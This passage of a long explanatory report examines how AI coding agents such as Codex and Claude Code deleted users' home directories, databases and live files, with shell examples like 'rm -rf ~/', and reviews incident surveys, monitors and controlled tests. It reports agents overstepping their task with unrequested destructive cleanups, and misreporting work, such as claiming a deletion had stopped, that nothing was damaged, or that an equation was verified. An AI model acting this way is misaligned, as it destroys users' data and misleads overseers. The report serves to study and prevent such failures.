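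Sol was also fairly good at asking permission when a written policy required it. In tests of operating a computer's graphical interface, it scored 0.93 for general confirmations, compared with 0.94 for GPT-5.5. The problem seems to arise when no policy mentions the action, which fits OpenAI's diagnosis.

Asking too often is also a fault, and OpenAI has a separate evaluation for agents that avoid doing a task by asking for needless confirmation. But a question about machines that didn't match the user's list would have been justified.

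### The deletions that users reported in July

On 10 July, the day after the general release, the technology investor Matt Shumer posted that Sol had "accidentally deleted almost ALL" of his Mac's files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), he was running Codex in "Ultra", a mode that gives the agent a lot of autonomy. A sub-agent, which handles part of the main agent's work, was reviewing something during a cleanup. It got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. It had deleted a large amount of data by the time Shumer stopped it.

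Three days later, the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted his whole production database. In *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, he says this had never happened to him with any other model. He had asked for seed data, made-up records used to fill a test database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the agent ran the project's tests and then a cleanup that included `TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`, which empties the users table and every table that refers to it. The test database address in the project's settings led to the live database.

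This was a probability error, and the agent wasn't the only one at fault, since anyone who ran those tests with those settings, including Lemos, could have wiped the database. But the agent could have seen from the address that the database was on Neon's servers, which is odd for work meant to stay on a local computer. Looking at the users table would probably have shown that the data was real, since real customers' records rarely look like test data.

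The developer Joey Kudish made a third complaint. Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* that Sol finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he hadn't requested. Sol passed a wrong or incomplete path to a sub-agent, which started deleting files from his home directory. Kudish recovered them from backups.

Both home-directory cases involve sub-agents, which are another possible source of false beliefs. A sub-agent has only the context that the main agent passes on. If the main agent has redefined "home" as a temporary folder but doesn't pass that on, the sub-agent will take "home" to mean the user's actual home directory.

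### How `$HOME` can point to the wrong folder

On a Mac or Linux computer, `HOME` is an environment variable, a named value that programs can look up. It normally holds the location of the user's home directory, such as `/Users/ana`, where most people keep nearly all their files. The shell replaces `$HOME` in a command with that location.

A programmer sometimes changes the variable on purpose. A program under test might save its settings in the home directory, so the programmer points `HOME` to an empty temporary folder and deletes that folder afterwards:

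```
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)   # create a temporary folder and use it as HOME
npm test                   # run the tests
rm -rf "$HOME"             # delete the temporary folder
```

These lines are safe if one shell runs them in order. But some harnesses start a new shell for each command, and the change doesn't carry over. `$HOME` is then `/Users/ana` again, and the last line deletes Ana's files.

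A single line can also delete the wrong directory. `HOME=/tmp/trial rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the real home directory, not the `/tmp/trial` it appears to target, because the shell inserts the old value of `$HOME` before it applies the new one.

These are possible versions of the error, because Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, described it only in outline. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, he said OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions. Most commonly, he said, the model tries to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory and "mistakenly deletes $HOME instead".

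Shumer's case may have differed slightly, since the command in the Incident Database's account contains the full path `/Users/mattsdevbox` instead of the variable. Perhaps the log shows the command after the shell had filled in the value. But if the sub-agent typed the path itself, the error was easier to catch, because a folder directly under `/Users` is nearly always somebody's home directory.

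Either way, Sottiaux's explanation describes a probability error. The agent meant to delete a temporary folder, and deleting the home directory didn't help with the task. These users didn't need to forbid it, since people don't think to tell an agent not to delete their home directory. The agent was also careless, because it could have run `echo "$HOME"` in the same way as the deletion and seen the location first, in a fraction of a second.

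Techzine and others applied this explanation more widely than Sottiaux did. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* mentions the deletion of whole production databases and says the problem almost always involves `$HOME`. Sottiaux said "most commonly", and the deletion of Lemos's database did not involve that variable.

### Full-access mode and the word "honest"

Sottiaux said these deletions were most common in full-access mode with both the sandbox and auto review off. Auto review is an automated check that can reject high-risk actions. Shumer acknowledged that he had used full access, and *Directory Change Triggered Failure* says Lemos had too. The approval requests in OpenAI's safer "Auto" preset would probably have interrupted both deletions, though a user who approves most requests might have approved them anyway.

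Many programmers blamed the users. In the discussion under Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), one commenter wrote that Codex leaves full access off and auto review on by default, so Shumer must have changed both. Another replied that ordinary programs have had full access to the home directory for decades. People don't blame users for installing a text editor that could delete all their files, because text editors don't do that.

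Sottiaux didn't excuse the model on those grounds either, saying OpenAI didn't want it to behave this way "even when a user operates the model in full-access mode". He said such deletions happened "extremely rarely", which several commenters doubted. He gave no figure, and one can't be calculated from social media reports.

Other commenters objected to "honest". They argued that software can't be honest or dishonest, and that OpenAI was using a human excuse for a defect. They have a point about the tone, but "honest mistake" usefully conveys that the agent didn't intend the loss, and Anthropic uses it the same way. An honest mistake can still be careless, as this one was.

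### The August fix and the later models

In July, Sottiaux promised new instructions for the model, more encouragement to use safer permission settings, additional safeguards in the harness and a detailed post-mortem within days. The changes arrived by August. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which relays an article in The Decoder, Codex now verifies the target of a deletion command before running it. OpenAI also closed a route by which users could enter full-access mode by accident. The existence of that route weakens the argument that everyone in that mode had chosen the risk, although Shumer has not said he entered it by accident.

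Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* describes a follow-up from Sottiaux that may be the promised post-mortem. OpenAI told Codex to stop reusing system variables such as `$HOME` for temporary folders, improved its automated checks for dangerous deletions and added safety training through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. There doesn't seem to be a fuller public account that includes the commands and the reasoning that preceded them.

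The instruction about variables is a good one. If the agent stores its temporary folder's path in a dedicated variable, such as `TRIAL_DIR`, and that variable is not set in a new shell, `rm -rf "$TRIAL_DIR"` receives an empty path and deletes nothing. The agent can still make the same mistake, but it would no longer delete the home directory.

Checking the target protects against more kinds of path error, but it might not have helped in the other two cases. Lemos's agent sent a command to a database, which a check on file deletions might not catch. The agent at OpenAI may have correctly identified the machines it was cleaning up. It needed to compare them with the user's list and then stop. Whether the new training helps in that case depends on what OpenAI rewarded. Training a model to avoid deleting home directories is much easier than training it to ask before doing anything the user hasn't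 permitted.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, and at least one complaint about GPT-6 Sol resembles the earlier ones. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a user called lasertiger reports asking Codex only to restart a Linux server. The user says the agent wrecked systemd, which starts and manages most other programs on such a server, and destroyed containers, the packages that applications run in, at a cost of more than $10,000. One unconfirmed complaint can't show whether the newer models do this more or less often than GPT-5.6. If the report is accurate, though, the agent went far beyond its instructions, and a check on home directories wouldn't have stopped it.

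### What counts as misalignment

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* is only partly right that OpenAI's system card had already documented the behaviour seen in the July deletions. The card mentions carelessness with destructive actions, but it attributes misaligned coding behaviour to overeagerness and permissive reading of instructions. Neither explains why an agent would confuse a temporary folder with a home directory. Kudish's agent was both overeager and mistaken, since it started a cleanup nobody had requested and then got the path wrong.

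Whether the virtual-machine and `$HOME` deletions both count as misalignment depends on the definition. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, defined alignment narrowly in his 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"* as an AI trying to do what a person wants. By this definition, an AI can, like a human assistant, misunderstand a request or overlook a side effect and still be aligned.

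The case for this definition is that the two kinds of failure need different remedies and may change differently as models improve. An agent that is trying to help should be less likely to delete a home directory if it knows the shell better, but the same knowledge would make an agent with the wrong aim more effective at pursuing it.

By Christiano's definition, the `$HOME` deletion was probably an aligned agent's mistake. The virtual-machine case is harder to classify because the summary doesn't show whether the agent thought machines 5, 6 and 7 were the ones the user meant or only wanted to be able to report that three machines were gone. It was trying to do what the user wanted only in the first case.

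Carelessness can reflect more than a lack of ability. If a human assistant knew how to check a path but never did so before deleting a client's files, we would eventually doubt that the assistant was trying to serve the client. One unchecked `rm` doesn't show that a model isn't trying to serve its user, but repeatedly skipping checks it knew how to make would be harder to excuse.

OpenAI's level 3 depends on how a reasonable user would react, not on what the agent was trying to do. This suits a company that has to compare models across huge numbers of sessions. Users lose their files whatever the agent intended, and a definition that required bad intent would miss a model that became more careless with each release. Both deletions would qualify, since hardly anyone would expect either one and almost everyone would object. That grade would be consistent with Sottiaux's "honest mistake", because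 level 3 doesn't require intent.

The wording of Level 3 is slightly circular, however, because it covers *misaligned behaviour* that a reasonable user would object to. It grades how serious misalignment is without fully defining it. If any unexpected loss counted, an ordinary backup script with a mistyped folder name would be misaligned, and the word would mean little more than "harmful bug". The card's general description helps because it includes carelessness that causes destruction beyond the scope of the task. The `$HOME` deletion fits that description, but OpenAI has not said how its monitor would grade it.

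METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has a stricter standard. Its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes only cases where an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions, and it contained 44 in June 2026. METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). The scores depend on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception. No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence in its logs.

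METR is looking for signs that an agent might one day escape human control, and accidents provide little evidence about that. An agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake will usually stop when somebody points it out, but one that knowingly exceeds its limits may also hide what it did. If METR included every mistyped path, the cases that matter most for this purpose would be harder to find.

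The `$HOME` deletion wouldn't meet METR's standard. The virtual-machine case might, because the agent apparently knew that the machines had different names and went ahead without asking. But if OpenAI is right that its models read permission too broadly, the agent may have thought the user would approve, in which case it didn't deliberately act against the user's intentions. There is also little sign of deception, since the agent acknowledged the possible loss. Another case from the same card fits the standard better. Sol edited a draft research paper to say that it had computed and verified an equation when, according to the monitor, it knew it had not.

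METR's total also depends on what companies publish. Of its incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often. The total doesn't include the July deletions because it predates GPT-5.6's general release.

OpenAI's broad label can cover both deletions, but it doesn't help an engineer prevent the next one. It is more useful to ask whether the agent would have stopped if it had correctly identified its target. In the `$HOME` cases, the agent would almost certainly not have deleted the user's real files if it had known that the variable still pointed to them. The agent at OpenAI apparently knew that machines 5, 6 and 7 didn't match the names it had been given. It may not have known what was on them, but the mismatch alone was reason enough to ask.

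## Claude Code, 2025 to 2026: cleanup commands that reached the user's own files

The Codex agents that deleted home directories in July 2026 were wrong about where the variable `$HOME` pointed. Seven months earlier, Claude Code had deleted a home directory with a command that named it outright. A Reddit user called LovesWorkin had asked it to clean up the packages in an old repository, and it ran this:

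```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The case rests on that one user's post, copied elsewhere as *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. The user showed the log to Claude afterwards, and Claude identified the command. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation on his website on 9 December. This spread the story but didn't verify it.

### One argument too many

In `rm -rf`, the `-r` makes `rm` delete folders and their contents, and the `-f` turns off confirmation. The rest of the line lists the items to delete, separated by spaces. `tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/` are project folders, but `~` is shorthand for the user's home directory. The shell replaces `~` with the full path before `rm` starts, as it does with `$HOME`.

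`rm` then deletes each item on the list, whether it is one of the three leftovers from an old project or the fourth item, which holds nearly all the user's files. One stray argument is therefore enough to delete them. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* attributes the loss to a "trailing slash", but `rm -rf ~` would delete the same directory without one.

The user lost the Mac's desktop files, its stored passwords and Claude's login details. Docker, which sells sandboxes for coding agents, says the files could not be recovered, but in the post the user was still asking whether anything could be done.

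Nobody has established why the agent added `~/`. Docker suggests that it may have taken "clean up" to include the home directory, or copied a pattern from its training data. Another bug report that Docker describes, from November 2025, offers a better clue. According to that report, Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~`, and when it later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell expanded `~` to the home directory.

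LovesWorkin's repository may have contained a stray folder like that. A listing that marks folders with a slash would then have shown `tests/`, `patches/`, `plan/` and `~/`, and the agent could have copied all four names into its command. This is a guess, but it would explain why the destructive argument looks like the harmless ones. It would also make the deletion a probability error, since the agent would have thought `~/` was junk. Using `./~` in the command instead would have safely removed the stray folder, because the shell expands `~` only at the start of a word.

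If the agent was only repeating a familiar pattern, it may have made no estimate. It misjudged the harm only if it knew that `~/` was the home directory and thought the loss minor, and nothing in the post suggests that.

Some programmers doubted the whole story. In tamnd's Hacker News discussion *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter found it hard to believe that somebody who could read a log had no backup. But many capable people have no backup, and the similar bug report makes the deletion easier to believe.

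### Through 614 junctions into the live files

In September 2026 a developer named Craig asked Claude Code to make 11 repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten repairs went well. The last required a fresh "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the agent found that the existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror. That mirror contained 614 *junctions*, Windows folders that hold no files themselves but point to other folders on the same computer.

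Suppose `mirror\data` is a junction that points to `live\data`. A program that opens or deletes `mirror\data\2019.csv` is then opening or deleting `live\data\2019.csv`. The safe way to clear the mirror is to remove the junction itself, which leaves the live folder untouched. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted the files in the folders they pointed to.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files in 103 seconds. The mirror accounted for 7,332 of them, and Craig concluded that the other 48,218 were live files. The agent then told him to "stop and read this" because it had broken something.

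The script also deleted much of the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* reports that Git could still list 7,221 file paths but no longer had the files' contents. The history was in the same folder tree as the files, and Craig had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Many Reddit users blamed him for not having one. A copy would have reduced the loss, but the lack of one didn't cause the deletion.

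This account also depends on one user's post, which has since disappeared from Reddit, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. Centrum.cz reports that the agent wrote the script in Python and meant it not to follow symbolic links, another kind of pointer to a file or folder. If the account is accurate, the agent had foreseen that a link might lead out of the mirror and had tried to prevent it. But Python's usual test for a symbolic link returns false for a junction, so a script that relies on this test treats a junction as an ordinary folder.

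The agent would have had no reason to include that protection if it had thought the live files were worthless. It misjudged the probability of harm, wrongly believing that its script couldn't reach files outside the mirror. It also broke the instruction to leave the originals alone, but apparently without knowing it, so it didn't discount the instruction.

A dry run, in which a script prints what it would delete without deleting it, might not have helped much here. At DataTalks.Club, a dry run would have listed the live database. In this case, every path on the list could have begun with `mirror\`, even those that led to live files. The best clue would have been the total number of files listed, at more than seven times the number in the mirror. A better check would have found each file's true location and refused to delete anything outside the mirror.

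### Fifty minutes in October

The two earlier deletions finished too quickly for anyone to do much about them, but in October 2026 a Windows 11 user reported on GitHub that Claude Code had spent about 50 minutes deleting 116 GB of personal files and projects. CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* retells the report without giving the command, so the details here are a second-hand version of one user's account.

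The user had asked Claude Code to analyze a machine-learning competition, and it started several helper agents. According to CNews, one of them decided to delete the temporary files left by the analysis, though the article's headline states that the user asked for the cleanup. A mistake in the helper's command extended the deletion to the user's own files.

The user tried to stop the deletion and got a reply that the task had stopped, but it continued. Claude Code then checked that the main folders, such as Documents and Downloads, still existed and concluded that nothing was damaged, although the folders' contents were already gone. Some projects survived in online repositories, but the user couldn't recover most of the files.

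The first mistake was a probability error much like the others, since the helper meant to delete temporary files. The later mistakes are more interesting because the agent had much better evidence of danger by then. Its user had told it to stop, and checking properly would have taken a few seconds. If the deletion ran at an even pace, it destroyed about 2.3 GB a minute, so if the user stepped in after ten minutes, stopping then could still have saved more than 90 GB.

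The false report that the task had stopped may not have been the model's fault. On Windows, closing a program doesn't automatically close the programs it started. If the harness ended the helper agent but left its deletion command running, "task stopped" would have been true only of the helper. The agent could have checked by listing the running programs or seeing whether free disk space was still rising.

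The folder check was a worse mistake. A recursive deletion has to empty a folder before removing it, so we would expect the top-level folders to still be there halfway through. If the agent thought damage was 50% likely, and an unfinished deletion leaves these folders in place 90% of the time, seeing them should have lowered its estimate only to about 47%. The agent instead treated the check as conclusive. Listing the contents of Documents would have shown the damage.

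This was another probability error, because the agent underestimated the chance that harm had happened and was still happening. It did check, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought the files didn't matter.

The user also found the Recycle Bin empty, although CNews mentions an initial order not to touch it. If the user gave that order, the agent may have discounted it. But Windows keeps the bin's contents in a hidden folder on the same drive, so a deletion aimed at the wrong place could have erased them too.

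### Whether a skipped check shows that the files seemed worthless

As with Gemini CLI, running a recursive deletion without listing the target is better evidence that the agent was overconfident than that it cared too little about what it might destroy. An agent that is sure a folder holds only temporary files has no reason to think about the user's photographs.

A better argument for a stakes error is based on the agent's habits rather than any single command. Suppose one recursive deletion in 100,000 hits a home directory worth $20,000. The average loss is then 20 cents per deletion, while listing the target's contents first costs perhaps a cent, so the agent should list them every time, even when it is confident. An agent that never does so must be underestimating either how often it makes such mistakes or how much they cost, but we can't tell which from the skipped listing alone.

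A case from August 2026 suggests that it's usually the first. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude for a script to clear out the temporary folders that agents leave behind. Claude tested whether the script's safeguards would recognise the home directory as dangerous to delete, and they did. The test then cleaned up after itself and deleted the home directory, because it used one variable name for two purposes. A simplified version would look like this:

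```
target=$(mktemp -d)     # a temporary folder for the test
target="$HOME"          # same name: is this one protected?
is_protected "$target"  # yes, as it should be
rm -rf "$target"        # clean up the "temporary folder"
```

The agent tested whether the home directory was protected, so it clearly treated losing it as harmful, but it lost track of what the variable held. Guillemot recovered most of his data from Git, session logs and other sources.

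The harness had flagged the work as risky and switched from Claude Fable to older models, ending with Claude Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware thinks the switch contributed to the error. It may have, but newer models make similar mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that Opus 5 mistook a user's profile directory for a temporary backup.

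### Recent deletions and Anthropic's advice

Users who weren't programming have lost files too. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in his old lecture notes. He came back from lunch to a message saying that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes from 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered the files from Dropbox and that it is unknown which Claude model was involved. The story comes from Baude's own account, which doesn't explain why updating page numbers led Claude to delete files.

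A month earlier, a developer had posted on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had deleted the contents of his computer's C: drive, where Windows is normally installed. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* reports that he suspected a syntax error in a PowerShell command and recovered about 98% of his data. Bliźniuk (2026), in *Claude skasował cały dysk programisty. Anthropic ma dla niego jedną poradę*, likewise credits a backup with saving him. This is again one user's account, and the cause he gives is a preliminary guess.

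Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the developer should use auto mode, which would very probably have blocked the deletion. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky commands in place of a person. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It doesn't receive the output of earlier commands either, because the output could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

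Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study where human testers caught 13.6%. It also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found an unrequested action at least as harmful as deleting rows from a production database in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of that gap.

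Auto mode would probably have caught the December command, because `~/` appears explicitly in it and has nothing to do with cleaning up a repository. The September script would have been harder to catch. The reviewing model would have received a request to rebuild the mirror and a script that deleted the old one while avoiding symbolic links. Without information about the junctions, it could easily have made the same mistake as the agent. A PowerShell syntax error would require it to detect something the agent had missed.

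Cherny may still be right about the C: drive, but the 89% figure comes from clearly dangerous commands, while these agents ran commands they had judged safe. Anthropic has published a separate miss rate for overeager actions but not for honest mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic made auto mode require approval before running `rm -rf` on a variable whose value it can't determine, which addresses one common kind of honest mistake.

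### Why users switch the checks off

The developer with the C: drive replied that he had turned the checks off so that Claude could work for hours without him. Many users want the same. One commenter in the Hacker News discussion called AI tools "honestly unusable" with permission prompts on, because they appeared every 3 to 15 seconds. But another commenter approved every command and still found the agent much faster than working alone. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that with the default prompts "you can't kick off a large task and walk away".

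That is a good objection to approving every command by hand but a weaker one to auto mode, which Anthropic built for long runs. Auto mode still hands the decision back to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and if Claude Code is running without an interface, the run ends. An agent left working overnight might therefore stop at midnight, but an unfinished job usually does much less harm than an erased drive.

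Leaving the prompts on doesn't guarantee safety either. Docker describes an October 2025 report from Mike Wolak, a developer who had them on, that Claude Code ran `rm -rf` from the root of his Linux system and deleted every file his account owned.

Some users prefer to write their own rules. One Hacker News commenter had set up Claude Code to reject every `rm -rf`, and another asked whether the rule would also stop a deletion written in Python, as the September script was. A sandbox would restrict such a script, but Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in one doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows. The sandbox also has to be narrow enough, because if Craig's had included both the mirror and the live project, the script could still have deleted both.

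Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. The users in these cases had asked for things like tidying a repository, rebuilding a test copy and correcting page numbers, so they were unlikely to think the advice applied to them.

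## What surveys and controlled tests show about the cause

Nearly every diagnosis so far depends on one user's post or one company's statement. Two surveys from 2026 pool hundreds of such reports, so they can show which failures recur. The best way to find a deletion's cause is to rerun it with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a reported incident. Researchers can do this in experiments, but most existing experiments test something slightly different from accidental deletion.

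### Two surveys of reported failures

Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports of agents misusing files date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most were GitHub issues, which are public bug reports for a software project. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand and had an AI agent label all 290. They then compared its labels with their own for the first 100 and reviewed its labels for the other 190.

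Among the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, such as damage to system files or the user's own documents. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover the data, 40% involved permanent loss of at least some of it, and 31% involved data the user could recover easily, for example through Git.

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied a wider range of failures, including leaked passwords and false claims to have finished a job. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues from 13 AI coding systems and used a vote of three language models to narrow these to 789 that appeared to describe a safety problem. Human reviewers confirmed 547 of them. In two trial rounds, the other annotators agreed almost perfectly with the lead author's labels.

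The most common failure, with 221 incidents, was breaking a user's constraint or instruction. Destructive operations came second with 134 incidents in which commands permanently deleted data, code or system files without authorisation. Al Hasan and Biswas also reviewed 185 academic papers on the safety of AI-written code, published up to the end of 2025, and none covered destructive operations. This gap helps explain why most of the relevant experiments are recent.

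Of the 547 incidents, 326 were graded 4 or 5 on a scale from 1, for trivial matters of style, to 5, for immediate and irreversible harm. The grades measure how bad the result was, not whether the agent underrated the stakes. An agent that mistakes a live folder for a temporary one can cause a level 5 loss even if it is right that temporary files are worthless. The scale also mixes the size of a loss with whether anyone can undo it. One of its level 5 examples is $2,400 of wasted cloud spending, which many companies would prefer to a two-day outage that they could recover from.

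Both teams also assigned causes, and one incident could have several. Some of their categories correspond fairly well to the three errors:

| Survey | Cause | Reports | Closest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (290 reports) | Used a tool incorrectly | 27 | Probability error |
| | Went beyond the scope of the task | 50 | Unclear |
| | Ignored an instruction | 38 | Discounted instruction |
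| | Instruction had dropped out of the context | 28 | None of the three |
| Al Hasan and Biswas (547 incidents) | Failed to prioritise an instruction | 244 | Discounted instruction |
| | Did not recognise that something was critical to security | 141 | Stakes error |
| | Had a false picture of the system or plan | 136 | Probability error |
| | Failed to retrieve the current state of the system | 105 | Probability error |

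Al Hasan and Biswas found a failure to prioritise instructions in 45% of incidents, which suggests that discounted instructions are the biggest problem. But Zhong and colleagues found an ignored instruction in only 13% of their reports. The gap is partly because Zhong and colleagues also included security flaws that had not yet harmed anyone, and the two studies also used different labels. Al Hasan and Biswas think the model's attention favours the main task over prohibitions such as "do not modify the database". That may be right, but the GitHub issues often leave out the user's exact prompt and rarely include a record of the agent's internal steps, so it's hard to tell whether an agent gave an order little weight or misread it.

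In one of their main examples, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to modify any existing code and only to add new code. The agent changed a configuration file, `wrangler.toml`, and the system failed to start. The agent then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. It's unclear whether it ignored the order or thought that a configuration file didn't count as code, much as Replit's agent may have thought that a database push was outside a "code freeze".

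The category closest to a stakes error in either survey is failing to recognise that something is critical to security. Al Hasan and Biswas write that such agents treat a login module or a file of passwords like any other text file. In their example, an agent investigating an authorisation error searched the developer's computer, found secret keys and put them in a web request, which exposed them in another company's logs. The agent clearly knew what the keys were for. It may have thought that exposing them hardly mattered, or it may not have realised that anyone would log the request, which would be a probability error. Zhong and colleagues have no category for stakes errors, so their survey doesn't show how common such errors are.

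### Why reports cannot give a rate

Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate how often a task goes wrong, because their sample contains only confirmed failures. Nobody knows how many deletions agents carried out in the same months without a complaint. Claude Code accounts for 97 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, more than any other agent, but this may only mean that it has many users and a busy issue tracker. The number of failures that Al Hasan and Biswas tagged roughly doubled between June and July 2025, but this could reflect worse agents, more users or more willingness to complain.

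Differences in reporting can also distort how common each cause appears. Suppose 1,000 people lose files because an agent confused two folders, and another 1,000 because an agent ignored an instruction. If 2% of the first group and 6% of the second report it publicly, a survey of those reports would include 20 cases of confusion and 60 of ignored instructions, although the two were equally common. Such a gap is plausible because someone whose agent broke a written rule has a clear complaint and can quote the rule, while someone who left a production password in a test file may prefer to keep quiet.

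An even more basic problem is that people report deletions that turned out badly. An agent might correctly follow a rule of asking before it deletes something only when the expected loss is more than the $5 cost of asking. If the data is worth $100,000 and there is a 1 in 25,000 chance that anyone needs it, the expected loss is $4, so the agent deletes it without asking. If it does this a million times, it will destroy about 40 things that people wanted, and all 40 could end up in a survey looking like serious misjudgements. A count of losses alone therefore can't separate bad decisions from bad luck, though the actual cases contain better evidence of error, such as skipped checks that would have taken a second.

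Surveys also depend on accurate accounts of each incident. Amazon and the Financial Times still disagree about what caused the Kiro outage, and incident databases still list Anuraag Gupta's files as permanently lost, although he found them. METR's list has a different bias because it deliberately excludes accidents.

### When the agent lacks information

If a false belief causes a deletion, an agent that learns the truth should avoid the deletion or try to reverse it. Zhong and colleagues tested something close to this with YoloFS, a file system they built for coding agents. YoloFS keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, it takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files that command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach.

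Researchers gave agents 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. In eight of the tasks, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so the agents left them in place for the user to accept or reject.

An agent that thought the lost files were worthless would have had little reason to restore them, so in those eight tasks the agents seem to have lacked information about the damage rather than concern about it. But the researchers had chosen commands whose effects were hard to predict, so the agents were bound to be missing information at first. We therefore can't use the test to estimate what share of real deletions happen because of missing information. Undoing a change in YoloFS also takes very little effort, so an agent might use one command to restore a file that it wouldn't have spent five minutes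 asking about.

A system like this might have saved Craig's options data. YoloFS runs on Linux and he was using Windows, but a Windows equivalent could have shown the agent that its script was deleting files from the live folders, and would have kept the originals. Such a system would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent there deleted a disk on Railway's computers and changed nothing locally.

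Warnings can give an agent the missing information before it acts. Wang and colleagues tested warnings that identified both a hazard and its consequence, which would help an agent that underestimates either the probability of harm or its severity. We therefore can't tell from the warnings' success which mistake the models were making.

Al Hasan and Biswas describe a near miss in which the false belief is easier to see. An agent was relying on an out-of-date `CLAUDE.md`, a project's file of standing notes for Claude Code, which was eight days behind. The agent concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. It could have discovered the mistake by reading the current production file. An agent that considered the login system unimportant wouldn't have planned to rebuild it, so a probability error fits much better than a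 stakes error. Acting on something unverified was also the most common way that agents went wrong in Zhao and colleagues' failed runs.

### When the user sets a limit

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much written limits affect models' behavior, though its tests didn't involve deletion. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models opportunities to do things that people would disapprove of. For example, a model sorting workplace messages could hide one that recommended discontinuing the AI, and a model filtering spam could bury a security alert.

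The researchers built 11 such scenarios and varied 12 features of each, collecting more than 600,000 samples. Some features were instructions, such as telling the model to avoid misaligned behaviour, or to act independently instead of consulting people. Others were facts about the situation, such as whether anyone would review the model's actions. For each run, the researchers set each feature at random, independently of the others. Runs with and without a particular instruction were therefore similar, on average, in every other respect, so the researchers could attribute a difference in behaviour to the instruction.

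They estimated the size of each effect with a logistic regression, which in simplified form is

**log(odds of a disapproved action) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂**

The odds are the chance that the model takes the action divided by the chance that it doesn't. The baseline for the model and scenario is b, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Adding to the log of the odds multiplies the odds. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or 33% to 50%.

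Instructions to avoid acting in ways people would disapprove of and instructions about acting independently were among the four features with the largest effects. Both mattered for weak and strong models. This counts against the idea that models generally disregard written limits. But a limit that halves the odds of a bad action can still leave many bad actions, and these were mostly general instructions about conduct rather than orders to leave a particular database alone. Hiding a message also differs from deleting something by mistake, because the model has the message in its context and hides it deliberately.

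A user who leaves a coding agent running overnight may write "keep going and don't ask me anything," meaning only to avoid interruptions. Like a prompt that stresses persistence, this instruction to work independently makes stopping to ask seem like a worse option, and the model may also treat it as permission for actions the user never considered.

Often the user sets no limit. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, for example, most of the agents asked to tidy up a project deleted `.env.old`. They may have thought the file was junk, or read "tidy up" as permission to delete anything that looked old.

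Instructions lost from the context during long sessions may be a shrinking part of the problem. Al Hasan and Biswas tagged 22 failures in September 2025 in which an agent lost track of constraints or the state of a project, but only 7 in December, even though December's total of tagged failures was among the highest in their data. They suggest that models with longer contexts may be the reason, but they can't confirm it because many reports don't include the model version.

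### Whether agents respond to the size of the loss

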